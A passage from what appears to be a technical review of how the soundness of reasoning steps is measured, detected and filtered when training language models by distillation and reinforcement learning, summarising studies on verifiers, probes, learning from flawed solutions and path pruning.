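They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small model from 2024, with RLVR on each of 40 tasks, mostly puzzles and algorithm exercises. CIR fell on 19 tasks and SR fell on 17. CIR ended below 0.1 on 18 of the 40 tasks. To check whether low scores meant that the reasoning didn't help the model answer, they trained a second version to answer without writing any steps. On tasks where both measures ended below 0.15, the version trained to reason was on average 0.053 less accurate than the one that answered directly. On the other tasks, it was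 0.18 more accurate.

On the hardest level of the MATH benchmark, both measures rose instead of declining, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42, while accuracy went from 11% to 56%. Reasoning seems to become idle mainly where a model can learn the task without it. On eight tasks where reasoning did become idle, SFT on 64 worked examples from a stronger model before RLVR raised the final CIR from about 0.05 to about 0.4. Adding either CIR or SR to the reward also improved both measures, at roughly the same accuracy.

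Neither measure tests whether the steps are true. The model wrote the solution with the false triangle after training on MATH, where both measures had gone up. Following the solution's steps leads to 4.5, and the model may well have relied on them to reach that answer.

### Finding the bad steps

Studies score every other detector against human readers' judgments, so the readers have no accuracy figure of their own, though they can make mistakes. The readers for Mang and colleagues could use web search and language models, but still set aside four problems that were too hard for them or that they could not interpret with confidence. At $27.50 an hour, human readers are also far too expensive for datasets with hundreds of thousands of solutions.

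**Model judges.** Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 295 of the 304 solutions that those readers found unsound, or 97%. It also rejected 93 of the 555 sound ones, so about a quarter of its rejections were wrong. The paper describes these as "very few spurious accusations", but the 98.1% precision it cites is the share of Gemini's approvals that the readers agreed with, not its rejections. Because Gemini is too strict, the verified Pass@N scores are probably somewhat too low. Other judges are too lenient, such as the two in the study by Rao and colleagues that found far fewer flawed solutions than the mathematics PhDs did.

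Guo and colleagues scored judges by F1, which combines the share of flawed solutions that a judge catches with the share of the solutions it flags that are actually flawed. QwQ-32B, which had written some of the solutions, scored 52.9%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 83.3%. The cheaper Gemini 2.0 Flash went from 75.9% to 82.8% when the prompt listed the kinds of error to look for, and to 83.4% when it also checked each step separately. These scores are less impressive than they look because so many of the solutions were flawed. On the 146 problems with a definite answer, a judge that rejected every solution would have an F1 of about 75%.

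Smaller judges are worse at identifying correct answers reached by unsound reasoning. Of the three that Mang and colleagues compared, their rubric-based reward model had the highest F1, at 0.69. A small model prompted with the six types of fault had an F1 of 0.55, and a process reward model, which scores solutions step by step, had 0.38. Of the solutions to which the rubric model gave full marks, 17.6% were still unsound.

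Developers also train models, called verifiers, to check answers. *PRIME* tests whether verifiers, and general models used the same way, notice a flawed derivation. It contains 2,530 responses with expert labels for both the final answer and the whole solution.

| Checker | Accuracy on the final answer | Accuracy on the whole solution | Accuracy on right answers with flawed derivations |
|---|---|---|---|
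| CompassVerifier-32B | 88.7% | 73.3% | 4.7% |
| SCI-Verifier-4B | 88.2% | 74.3% | 9.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 86.4% | 75.2% | 22.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 89.0% | 79.7% | 36.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 90.0% | 81.6% | 45.9% |

All five are about equally good at judging the final answer, but their rates of catching flawed derivations differ tenfold. The first two are specialised verifiers built to compare answers, and they do little else. The general models were also prompted to check the derivation, but the best of the five still missed more than half of the flawed ones. A filter with the best model's catch rate that rejected no sound solutions would lower the share of false positives in the earlier hard-problem example from 37.5% to about 24%. The test puts gpt-oss-120b at a disadvantage, because Wang, Guo and colleagues kept only responses on which that model had given inconsistent verdicts over eight trials.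 The best checkers on whole solutions were Gemini 2.5 Pro at 88.6% and GPT-5 at 88.1%.

An imperfect verifier can still be useful in training. When gpt-oss-120b rewarded Qwen3-14B-Base only for right answers with sound derivations, instead of for all right answers, the model's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 28.9% to 37.1%. Its average over seven tests rose from 43.2% to 47.1%, although its score on one of them, a broad test of graduate-level knowledge, fell from 41.3% to 31.6%. These tests grade only the final answer, so they do not show whether the reasoning became sounder.

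**Probes of hidden states.** A language model represents each token internally as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. *Where Does Reasoning Break?* (Alvarez and Baheri, 2026) trained a detector to recognise the first wrong step from how these numbers change between steps. The detector needs only one pass through the text and no judge model. Its AUROC is the probability that it rates a random bad step as more suspicious than a random good one, where 50% is chance. This was 99.8% on PRM800K, a large set of maths solutions with human labels for each step, but 75.0% on ProcessBench, a test of finding the first error. On ProcessBench it picked out the right step in only 34.4% of cases, compared with 46.3% for a simple measure of the model's uncertainty about each token. Another version of the detector reached an AUROC of 91.0% on ProcessBench, which shows that the hidden states contain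 information about errors, but it needs the correct labels as input and so cannot be used on new data.

The usable version also transferred badly. When the researchers trained it on one family of models and tested it on another, its AUROC fell to between 33% and 59%. On datasets left out of its training, it scored between 51% and 63%. A developer who switched to a new teacher would probably have to retrain the probe with new labels for individual steps. A probe also can't detect a false step if the hidden states look the same as they would for a true one.

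## What a student learns from flawed reasoning

No practical check finds every false step, so developers inevitably train students on some flawed reasoning. Experiments have found different amounts of harm from this. Some students hallucinate more than similar models trained without a teacher, while others learn nearly as much from wrong solutions as from right ones.

### Errors that students pick up from teachers

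Dankers and Raunak (2025), in *Memorization Inheritance in Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation for Neural Machine Translation*, trained large teacher models on 12 to 48 million translated sentences for each of five language pairs, such as English to German. Each teacher then retranslated the source sentences, and a smaller student trained on the teacher's translations. A baseline model of the student's size trained on the original translations, so it differed from the student only in which translations it learned to reproduce.

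On average, the students translated better than the baselines but hallucinated more. They got stuck in loops 31.0% more often, for example repeating the German phrase "in der Regel" ("as a rule"). This increase varied widely between language pairs, and there was none for Polish to English. The students also gave 13.8% more stock translations, which a model produces for at least five different sentences. Both faults are rare in everyday use.

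The teachers gave even more stock translations than the students did, so the students probably inherited that fault. But the teachers produced fewer loops than either of the smaller models, so the students must have amplified whatever looping they inherited. Training on the teachers' text also helped, because on the worst examples in the original data the students translated better than both the teachers and the baselines.

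Dankers and Raunak briefly fine-tuned each teacher on 500,000 examples that it could already translate confidently and almost exactly. Students of these teachers produced 58.9% fewer loops, with about the same translation quality. Fine-tuning the teachers on randomly chosen examples did not reduce loops.

These were dedicated translation systems, but language models can also mislead their students. In *Distillation Traps and Guards*, Zhan, Jing and colleagues (2026) link overconfident hallucinations in students to distorted signals from the teacher, including the teacher's own errors. They examined on-policy distillation and, for each prompt, compared the loss on the student's correct attempts with the loss on its incorrect ones. If an incorrect attempt has the lower loss, the teacher's signal in effect favors it.

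When Gemma 3 12B taught Gemma 3 4B, this happened on 23% and 27% of the prompts in two sets of maths problems. When Qwen3-32B taught Qwen3-1.7B, it happened on 35% and 38% of the maths prompts, and on 66% of the prompts in SuperGPQA, a test of specialist knowledge. With a smaller teacher, Qwen3-8B, the rate on SuperGPQA was 60%. The loss also depends on the student's probabilities and the length of the attempt, so these figures don't measure only the teacher's judgement. Zhan and colleagues then trained teachers to write more like their students, and the students learned more from these teachers than from ordinary distillation or SFT.

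### False facts in distilled models

Students trained on long reasoning also seem to state more false facts. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) compared four students of DeepSeek-R1 (1.5 to 14 billion parameters) with ordinary assistant models from the same families. The students hallucinated far more on three tests. The researchers read a set of errors and traced most of them to wrong reasoning steps.

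*Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) also found that reasoning models trained only with SFT on a teacher's outputs hallucinated more than their ordinary counterparts, in this case on SimpleQA and TriviaQA, two collections of short factual questions. But all four models trained with both SFT and reinforcement learning became more accurate. Both studies therefore found more hallucination in distilled students, but their results differ for reasoning models in general, since the first study also found more hallucination in DeepSeek-R1 itself.

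Neither study shows that the teacher's false statements caused the students' errors. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026) points out that comparisons between finished models don't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the data, the rewards and the training method all change together.

A student can also start to hallucinate after training on true facts. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) tested models on answering questions from memory, and varied how many of the fine-tuning examples contained facts the model did not already know. The models learned these examples slowly, and as they learned them, their tendency to hallucinate rose linearly, even about things they had known before. Distillation carries this risk because a large teacher usually knows many facts that a small student does not, so even a perfectly accurate teacher could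 make its student less reliable.

*How do language models learn facts?* (2025) found that fine-tuning a model on facts about new individuals quickly damaged its recall of the individuals from pretraining, and that mixing the old facts back in only partly helped. The old facts may still be in the model even when it fails to produce them. *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) reports that SFT reduced the share of exactly right answers on TriviaQA from 63.1% to 43.8%, but accuracy barely changed when the model could choose from a list of answers.

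*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) proposes two remedies. One keeps the model's output probabilities close to what they were before fine-tuning, which lets it learn new facts with less damage to old ones. The other freezes some of the model's parameters, which works when the model needs to learn a task but no new facts.

A student that trains on its own attempts can also learn false facts from them. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026) studies false statements in models' reasoning about trivia questions and concludes that the models memorise them.

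### Students that learn from wrong solutions

Experiments in mathematics are much more reassuring. In *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation*, Du, Kisačanin and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on just 50 long solutions by QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model. They tested the student on 256 competition problems, with 64 attempts at each. The student got 19.29% of its attempts right after training on solutions with right answers, and 21.21% after training on solutions with wrong answers. When the student's most common answer to each problem counted as its final one, both versions scored 33.59%.

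The small advantage of the wrong solutions is probably due to chance, because students trained on two other sets of 50 correct solutions scored 20.87% and 21.19%. Both kinds of model-written solution worked far better than careful human ones. Experienced problem solvers wrote four successive versions of solutions to the same 50 problems, and students trained on them scored between 3.9% and 5.5%.

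*Shape of Thought* (Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) reports a broader comparison. The teacher, Gemma-2-27B, attempted each training problem 64 times, and the researchers picked one attempt with a right answer and one with a wrong answer where possible. They fine-tuned smaller students on the right-answer attempts, the wrong-answer attempts or human solutions. The tests covered school competition problems (MATH500), grade-school word problems (GSM8K), short Python programs (MBPP) and Countdown, a puzzle where the player combines given numbers to reach a target.

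| Test | Student | Human solutions | Wrong answers | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | Gemma-2-2B | 17% | 19% | 23% |
| | Gemma-2-9B | 30% | 32% | 34% |
| GSM8K | Gemma-2-2B | 29% | 40% | 38% |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 39% | 59% | 58% |
| MBPP | Gemma-2-2B | 22% | 26% | 29% |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 40% | 43% | 49% |
| | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28% | 45% | 47% |
| Countdown | Gemma-2-2B | none available | 16% | 36% |
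| | Llama-3.1-8B | none available | 21% | 38% |
| | Qwen2.5-1.5B | none available | 18% | 34% |

Students trained on the wrong attempts outscored those trained on human solutions every time, but the human solutions were a weak baseline. Gemma-2-2B scored 17% on MATH500 after training on them, the same as it scored without fine-tuning when its prompt included four worked examples. A developer who already has a teacher needs to know whether filtering its output helps. Training on the right attempts gave better scores than training on the wrong ones in eight of the ten rows, and roughly doubled the score on Countdown. All of these figures are somewhat optimistic because they are the best scores each student reached during training.

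Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, damaged solutions in controlled ways to find out what the student model was learning from. They started with 4,618 correct solutions by QwQ-32B-Preview and used them to train Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Some changes affected the content of individual steps, and others how the steps fit together.

| Training data | Average over four maths tests |
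|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 54.2% |
| Right solutions, unchanged | 66.3% |
| Wrong solutions instead | 63.1% |
| Half of the digits randomised | 64.2% |
| 70% of the digits randomised | 62.0% |
| All digits randomised | 2.7% |
| Phrases such as "wait" removed | 63.0% |
| Two thirds of the steps shuffled | 57.2% |
| Two thirds of the steps deleted | 53.5% |
| Two thirds of the steps swapped for steps from other problems | 52.0% |

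The paper concludes that the structure of reasoning matters far more than its content. Shuffling the steps removed most of the benefit of training, even though each step and the worked solution at the end were unchanged. Training on correct solutions raised the student's average score by about 12 points, and training on wrong ones raised it by about 9. The difference is only 3.2 points, but it is roughly a quarter of the benefit. The paper lists an average of 56.7% for the model without fine-tuning, but its four scores average 54.2%.

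Wrong solutions from weak teachers can also help. In *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* (2025), training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on only the wrong solutions of a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher raised its average score from 30.71% to 43.77%, a better result than training it on all the teacher's solutions. With a larger teacher and a 14-billion-parameter student, the score was 53.53% after training on correct solutions, 50.28% on wrong ones and 50.02% on the unfiltered mixture.

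Student models don't show this tolerance on every task. *Reasoning Towards Fairness* (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on reasoning about reading-comprehension questions, then tested it on questions designed to reveal social bias. Training only on reasoning with right answers gave the highest accuracy in every category. Training on the full set came second, and training only on reasoning with wrong answers came last.

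### False steps in solutions with right answers

An outcome filter would have removed the wrong solutions in most of these experiments, but it keeps false positives. Setlur, Garg and colleagues had already studied these in *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning* (NeurIPS 2024). They had GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro write new problems and solutions in the style of GSM8K and MATH, then fine-tuned DeepSeek-Math-7B and Llama-2-7B on them. Test error fell roughly as $D^{-0.15}$ on GSM8K and $D^{-0.05}$ on the harder MATH, where $D$ is the number of examples. Doubling the data therefore removed about 10% of the errors on GSM8K and 3% on MATH.

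The students then wrote their own solutions, and the researchers kept those with right answers. Training on these worked as well as having twice as much data from the teachers. But as the researchers added more solutions to the same problems, the improvement levelled off, and on GSM8K the error eventually rose.

Researchers suspected that the student model was being harmed by false or irrelevant steps in its training solutions, which a check of the final answer could not detect. To test this, they collected steps that usually led the student to a wrong answer and inserted them into solutions that still ended correctly. A model trained on the altered solutions did worse than the student that had written the originals, and it often produced more of these misleading steps. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the false step comes just before a valid one, so the model can learn to treat it as a reason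 for what follows.

Their remedy was to find out which steps do the damage. Let $Q_i$ be the probability that the model reaches the right answer if it continues from step $i$ of a solution. The researchers estimated it by having the model finish the solution several times from that point. The value of the step is then

$$A_i = Q_i - Q_{i-1},$$

the amount by which it raises or lowers the chance of success. In each wrong attempt they located the step with the lowest $Q_i$, and trained the student to prefer a right solution over the attempt up to that step. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that raises the probability of a preferred text relative to a rejected one.

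This worked as well as having eight times as much teacher data. Error falls slowly with more data, so eight times the data corresponds to about a quarter fewer errors on GSM8K and a tenth fewer on MATH. But pairing whole right solutions with whole wrong ones brought no improvement over SFT.

However, $A_i$ measures whether a step helps the model reach the right answer, not whether the step is true. The path that counts 143 multiples of 7 below 1000 and then 13 multiples of 77 contains two mistakes that cancel out. After the first mistake, most continuations would subtract the correct 12 and get 131, so $Q$ might fall from 0.8 to 0.1. After the second, the subtraction gives the correct answer, 130, so $Q$ might rise to nearly 1. The method would penalise the first false step and reward the second.

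Researchers have since tried to teach models to recover from errors. In *Can Large Language Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?*, Amjith, Dusad and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B with reinforcement learning, starting some of its attempts with a deliberately flawed step and rewarding only correct final answers. The model solved 41% of ordinary problems, the same as a model trained without the flawed steps. On problems with a planted error, it solved 24%, compared with 19% for that other model and 20% for Qwen3-4B before reinforcement learning. Each test had only 100 problems, so each score has a standard error of about 4 points and the improvement could be due to chance. *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026) claims more broadly in its title that reinforcement learning can repair a student trained on corrupted reasoning.

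### Why the results differ

Random errors are much easier to tolerate than systematic ones, and a simple calculation shows why. Suppose a random digit from 0 to 9 replaces each digit in a solution with probability 0.7. The right digit still appears in

$$0.3 + 0.7\times 0.1 = 37\%$$

of places, while each wrong digit appears in only 7%. SFT pushes the student's probabilities towards these frequencies, so the right digit remains its most likely choice. When random digits replace every digit, each of the ten has a probability of 10% and the student can learn nothing about which one is right. This fits the collapse from 62.0% to 2.7% in the experiments of Li, Cao and colleagues.

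A teacher that repeats the same mistake in most of its solutions has the opposite effect, because the mistake becomes the student's most likely choice. The steps Setlur and colleagues inserted were systematic in this way, since they came from the student's own habits. Real teachers probably make both random and systematic errors, and none of these experiments varied only the randomness of the errors.

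How far an error spreads also matters. Havrilla and Iyer (2024), in *Understanding the Effect of Noise in LLM Training Data*, trained models on the written steps of simple algorithms. The models coped well with errors that stayed within one step, even when there were many, but errors that affected later steps did much more damage. Two later papers support the finding that models can tolerate contained errors. *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) found no clear loss of accuracy in Qwen3-4B after replacing parts of 5% to 20% of the training steps with random symbols or blanks. *Compositional Generalization from Learned Skills via CoT Training* (2025) found that models were largely unaffected when less than 20% of the data was noisy, but that noise in both steps of a two-step problem did much more damage than noise in only the second.

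Havrilla and Iyer expect the errors in large models' reasoning to be mainly the less harmful kind, which don't spread to later steps. The evidence is mixed. In the diagnostic run for *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT*, early errors typically carried through to the end. But that analysis covered 601 attempts with wrong answers, all of which an outcome filter would drop.

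Another explanation is that wrong solutions consist mostly of right steps. Chandra and colleagues read ten solutions with wrong answers and ten with right answers from each of two teachers. Six of the first teacher's wrong-answer solutions and seven of the second's had only minor problems, while four and two of their right-answer solutions, respectively, had fundamental flaws. These samples are tiny, but they suggest that a solution's final answer is only a rough guide to the quality of its reasoning, so a student would learn similar things from either group.

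To test this further, the researchers had the teacher write thoroughly flawed solutions, with invented formulas and false lemmas, and mixed them with solutions that had right answers. Gemma-2-2B's score on MATH500 fell from 23% with no flawed solutions to 18% when they made up a quarter of the data, 14% at half, 12% at three quarters and 8% when all were flawed. Before this training, the model scored 12% with no examples in its prompt, so training only on flawed solutions made it worse. The student's tolerance for wrong final answers therefore doesn't extend to solutions that are wrong throughout. The reasoning in a false positive could be mostly sound or wrong throughout.

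Chandra and colleagues put more weight on how closely the text resembles what the student would write. Gemma-2-9B scored 30% on MATH500 after training on human solutions and 37% after training on the teacher's paraphrases of them, which kept the same content. The second score was also higher than with the teacher's own correct solutions. Setlur and colleagues' finding that students learn efficiently from their own solutions is consistent with this. The resemblance helps explain why training on model-written solutions can work better than training on human ones, but not why wrong solutions work nearly as well as correct ones, since the same teacher wrote both.

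It is also unclear how to measure this resemblance. Alemohammad, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From*, trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on text that various models had written without a prompt. The student's own text helped most. Text from Llama-3.2-1B often did harm, although at one setting it was, on average, almost exactly as predictable to the student as the student's own text. Text from Qwen3-8B helped less than text from the weaker but more closely related Qwen2.5-7B. Predictability, the measure that Chandra and colleagues used, is evidently not enough to determine whether a student can learn from a text.

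Much of the disagreement may come from what the experiments measure. The studies that found tolerance of flawed reasoning in mathematics scored only final answers. *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025) also scored the reasoning. It trained small models to answer questions using traces that classify the question and identify the relevant information before the answer. One group of students trained on correct traces and another on incorrect traces, with correct final answers in both cases.

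On questions about time, the students trained on incorrect traces gave the best final answers. On two other datasets, the groups were about equally accurate. But the students trained on correct traces wrote more accurate traces, and on one dataset the accuracy of the other students' traces was poor. The researchers think the students trained on incorrect traces learned to write a false trace followed by a right answer because their data had that pattern. Such a student would score as well on a test of final answers as one that reasons soundly, and if a developer later used it as a teacher, its outputs would pass an outcome filter.

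This difference in measurement could also explain why flawed data looks more harmful in factual studies than in mathematical ones. Du and colleagues argue that 50 examples are too few to teach a model much new knowledge and instead bring out a more exploratory way of solving problems. Consistent with this, the same training did not produce a comparable improvement in students with 7 and 14 billion parameters. A capable student can learn from such examples to try several approaches and check its results, even if a calculation in them is wrong, because it can do its own calculations on a new problem. It can't work out a person's birthplace this way. If the training data contains a false birthplace, the student can only compare it with its memory from pretraining, and fine-tuning can make that memory harder to use.

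## Choosing and pruning reasoning paths

A teacher often produces several paths to the same right answer, and some may teach a student more than others. After checking the answers, developers can therefore refine the paths before training. The simplest methods choose one path from several or delete steps from a path, without adding new text.

Researchers can check whether refinement improved the data by reading the steps, by training a student model on them and testing it, or by having another model or an automatic metric grade the paths. Most of the evidence comes from the last two methods. A better student doesn't prove that the steps are more accurate, because students can also learn from false ones.

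### Choosing the most probable path

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *ReasonGRM*, chose among correct paths by how confidently the teacher had written them. Their goal was a judge model that reads two replies to a user, reasons about them and picks the better one. They first trained QwQ-32B with reinforcement learning that rewarded only right verdicts, then used it as the teacher. It made several attempts at each comparison, and they discarded the attempts with wrong verdicts. Each remaining path $R$, with its answer $a$, received the score

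$$R^*=\underbrace{\frac{1}{L_R}\sum_{i=1}^{L_R}p_i}_{\text{self-consistency}}\times\underbrace{\frac{1}{L_a}\sum_{j=1}^{L_a}p'_j}_{\text{validity}}.$$

Here $L_R$ and $L_a$ are the numbers of tokens in the path and the answer, and $p_i$ and $p'_j$ are the probabilities that the teacher gave to those tokens. The path with the highest score for each question goes into the training set unchanged. (Elsewhere, "self-consistency" usually means taking a majority vote over several attempts.)

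Suppose the teacher has written two paths to 130 in the maths problem. In the first, it counts 142 multiples of 7 and 12 multiples of 77, with some hesitation. The path's tokens have an average probability of 0.80 and the answer's tokens 0.95, so $R^*=0.76$. In the second, it confidently counts 143 and 13, and the averages are 0.90 and 0.95, so $R^*=0.855$. The method picks the second path, although both of its counts are wrong.

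Averaging also hides isolated unlikely tokens. In a path of 200 tokens, lowering one token's probability from 0.9 to 0.01 makes the whole path 90 times less likely, but it lowers the average token probability by less than 0.005.

Chen and colleagues trained three student models on paths chosen by $R^*$ and, separately, on correct paths chosen at random. Training on random correct paths raised scores on RewardBench, a test of picking the better reply, by between 4 and 11 points. Using $R^*$ to choose the paths raised them further, from 81.85 to 82.11 for Llama 3.1 8B, from 84.12 to 84.92 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 88.81 to 89.62 for Qwen2.5-14B. They call this advantage significant but give no margins of error for it. They also present $R^*$ as a way to reduce hallucination-prone data, but they base this on the students' scores rather than on reading the chosen steps. The method needs questions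 with clear right answers.

Choosing paths well made a larger difference in *P2S* (2026), which used the chosen paths to guide rewards in reinforcement learning. Replacing the filter with random choice lowered accuracy on DROP, a reading-comprehension test, by 4.5 points. This too is the student model's score, and other models did much of the grading.

A path's probability is a weak guide to its value for training. In *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five student models on solutions by eleven teacher models. They measured surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that the student assigns to a token. For the student Qwen2.5-7B, solutions by Magistral-Small had a lower average surprisal than those by Qwen3-8B (0.55 against 0.65), but training on them led to a lower score (47.6% against 52.0%). Solutions by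 GPT-OSS-20B had a much higher average surprisal (1.36) and led to a score of only 42.7%. A student seems to learn little from very familiar text, and very unfamiliar text is hard to learn from.

Their alternative is the average rank of a path's tokens among the student's predictions, divided by the tokens' average surprisal. The ratio is low when the student assigns the tokens low probability but still ranks them near the top of its predictions. It had an average rank correlation of 0.86 with the students' later performance. The ratio uses the student's probabilities, whereas $R^*$ uses the teacher's, so $R^*$ may behave differently.

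The second factor in $R^*$, the probability of the answer, can also be an unreliable sign of a good path. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) ran Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode on and off. A higher answer probability predicted a right answer with reasoning off, but a wrong answer with reasoning on. $R^*$ compares only right answers, so this reversal can't cause it to admit wrong ones.

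### Filtering with a model that scores steps

A process reward model offers a judgement from outside the teacher. It reads the problem $x$, the earlier steps $y_{<i}$ and the current step $y_i$, and returns a score

$$r_i=R_\phi(x,y_{<i},y_i),$$

where $\phi$ stands for its adjustable parameters. Developers can combine the step scores and keep the paths that exceed a threshold. The choice of combination matters. Nine steps with a score of 0.95 and one with 0.10 average 0.865, so a filter that uses the average could keep a path with one clearly bad step.

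A step's score can mean two things, as Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) explain in the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*. Some reward models learn to predict whether a step is correct, and others whether it is likely to lead to the right answer. Like the step values of Setlur and colleagues, a model of the second kind would reward the second of two errors that cancel out. Systems such as ReST-MCTS* and rStar-Math already use step scores to decide which partial solutions to extend while the teacher is writing. GroundedPRM checks the steps with external tools, so it depends less on a model's judgment.

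Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ClawTrack*, tested a step-level filter on agents, models that carry out tasks with tools such as email or a calendar. They collected about 20,000 attempts by strong models. Claude Opus 4.8 scored each turn $t$ of an attempt with the formula

$$s_t=g_t\,(0.4\,e_t+0.4\,i_t+0.2\,v_t),$$

where $g_t$ measures whether the turn served the goal, $e_t$ its efficiency, $i_t$ its use of information and $v_t$ its checking of results. A turn with an irrelevant goal therefore scores zero however well the agent carried it out. The researchers averaged the turns and trained students on the 5,000 successful attempts with the highest scores, or on 5,000 random successful ones.

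| Student | Average task score before training | After random successful attempts | After top-scoring attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.285 | 0.326 | 0.410 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.439 | 0.479 | 0.569 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.505 | 0.551 | 0.637 |

The filtered data improved the task score about three times as much as the random data did. The paper emphasises a different measure, the number of tasks a student passes at least once in three tries. The largest student passed 67 of the 229 test tasks after training on the random data and 86 after training on the filtered data. But passing also required a good process score from the same judge that selected the data, so the task score is the fairer test. The comparison also doesn't separate the quality of the steps from other differences between the two sets, such as which tasks or teachers the judge favoured.

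The judge's scores correlated at 0.91 with the average ratings of human readers. This is some direct evidence that the filter identifies good work, but its criteria mostly concern good working habits. A false statement lowers the score only if it affects one of those criteria.

Higher scores from a reward model don't always mean better training data. Qian, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Quality-Utility Paradox*, compared solutions to the same set of about 34,000 maths problems. A reward model gave GPT-5.2's solutions an average score of 1.88, and gave correct solutions from the student model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, an average of 1.47. Yet the student averaged 37.1% on five maths tests after training on its own solutions and 30.0% after training on GPT-5.2's.

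That result came from dynamic fine-tuning, a variant of SFT that gives less weight to tokens to which the student assigns low probability. This favours text that resembles the student's own. With ordinary SFT, GPT-5.2's solutions gave slightly better results, 23.3% against 22.7%. The experiment also compared two writers, so it doesn't show that a reward model would choose badly among reasoning paths from a single teacher.

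Another risk is that the filter is used on data unlike its training data. Liu and colleagues report that many reward models become less reliable when the subject, difficulty or format of the reasoning changes. A developer who uses a reward model on a new teacher's harder problems may face all three changes at once.

### Pruning steps that other paths lack

Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?*, look for bad steps without a separate judge. They assume correct steps recur across independently sampled paths, while flawed ones tend to appear in only one. In one example, a model reads that some quiet, seaworthy ships have powerful steam turbines and concludes that a particular ship has them. The false step doesn't affect the final answer, and other paths probably wouldn't contain it.

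Before building their method, the researchers tested the simpler remedy of showing models the right answer. This should help if models reason badly because they are unsure of the answer. Four models first looked for errors in other solutions, on 200 items for each of three kinds of error. Showing them the answer made no significant difference in 11 of the 12 comparisons and raised the combined score by only 0.02 in the other.

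The models then wrote reasoning for 125 problems from each of four datasets. All four models scored slightly lower on ROSCOE, a set of automatic metrics, when they were given the answers to grade-school maths problems. They scored slightly higher when given the answers on CosmosQA, a reading-comprehension dataset, but the metric used there compares the reasoning steps with the correct option, which the models could copy. The other two datasets showed no consistent effect.

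The evidence does not establish Ling and colleagues' conclusion that the flaws come from the structure of the reasoning rather than uncertainty about the answer. Finding errors in someone else's solution is a different task from writing one, and ROSCOE measures properties such as similarity to the problem text, not truth. Still, the pilot provides no evidence that showing the teacher the answer makes its reasoning steps sounder.

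The CRAFT method samples five paths per problem and prunes them in two modules. The first module finds words that occur in at least 30% of the steps and pass a threshold for importance. It then deletes steps whose word overlap with this set is more than one standard deviation below the average for that problem. Word overlap doesn't test meaning; for example, a step that counts 143 multiples of 7 has almost the same words as one that counts 142.

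In the second module, a language model turns each path into a graph, with steps as points and logical dependencies as links. A link's weight within a path is

$$w=0.7\,c+0.3\,J,$$

where $c$ is the model's stated confidence in the dependency and $J$ is the overlap in words between the two steps. CRAFT averages the weights over all five paths, counting zero where the link is missing, and deletes links below 0.3 and any steps left without links. A link that occurs in only one path can't survive, since its average is at most 0.2. One with a weight of 0.7 must occur in at least three paths. A third module then writes a new path from what remains, which goes beyond pruning.

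The two modules removed 72% of GPT-5.4-nano's steps on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad problems. Ling and colleagues infer from their results that most steps are correct, so many of the deleted steps must have been correct too. GPT-5.4-nano lost more steps than Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite because its paths agreed less often on how to divide up the same proof. On the maths datasets, a separate check for false arithmetic accounted for only 53 of about 47,000 steps flagged in the second module, although that count excludes steps that the other filters had already caught.

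CRAFT was more accurate than twelve other ways of using the same models in seven of eight combinations of model and dataset. Its lead over the strongest alternative was statistically significant in five of them. A test with a single path, which rules out agreement between paths, shows how much of this comes from that agreement.

| Model | Dataset | Ordinary reasoning | CRAFT, one path | CRAFT, five paths |
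|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | FLD (logic) | 77.0% | 78.4% | 82.8% |
| | ProofWriter (logic) | 84.6% | 97.8% | 97.2% |
| | Omni-MATH | 33.7% | 48.8% | 54.9% |
| | OlympiadBench | 44.1% | 58.1% | 60.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | FLD (logic) | 87.5% | 87.1% | 89.5% |
| | ProofWriter (logic) | 61.0% | 85.4% | 87.4% |
| | Omni-MATH | 45.1% | 61.8% | 62.6% |
| | OlympiadBench | 61.6% | 73.8% | 75.6% |

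With one path, CRAFT was on average 12.1 percentage points more accurate than ordinary reasoning. Four more paths added only 2.4 points, so most of the improvement must come from other parts of the system, such as writing the solution again step by step. On ProofWriter, CRAFT also rechecks the conclusion in an extra pass.

ROSCOE, an automatic metric, scored CRAFT's rewritten paths above ordinary reasoning on all four measures in the comparison: alignment with the problem, grammar, fluency and consistency with the premises. Ling and colleagues did not train a student model on the paths or have people check a sample of the steps, so it is unknown whether CRAFT's output makes better training data.

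### Errors that the teacher repeats

Agreement removes rare errors well, but it can protect common ones. Suppose a filter keeps a step if at least three of five paths contain it, and each path independently contains a certain error with probability $e$. The error survives with probability

$$\sum_{j=3}^{5}\binom{5}{j}e^j(1-e)^{5-j}.$$

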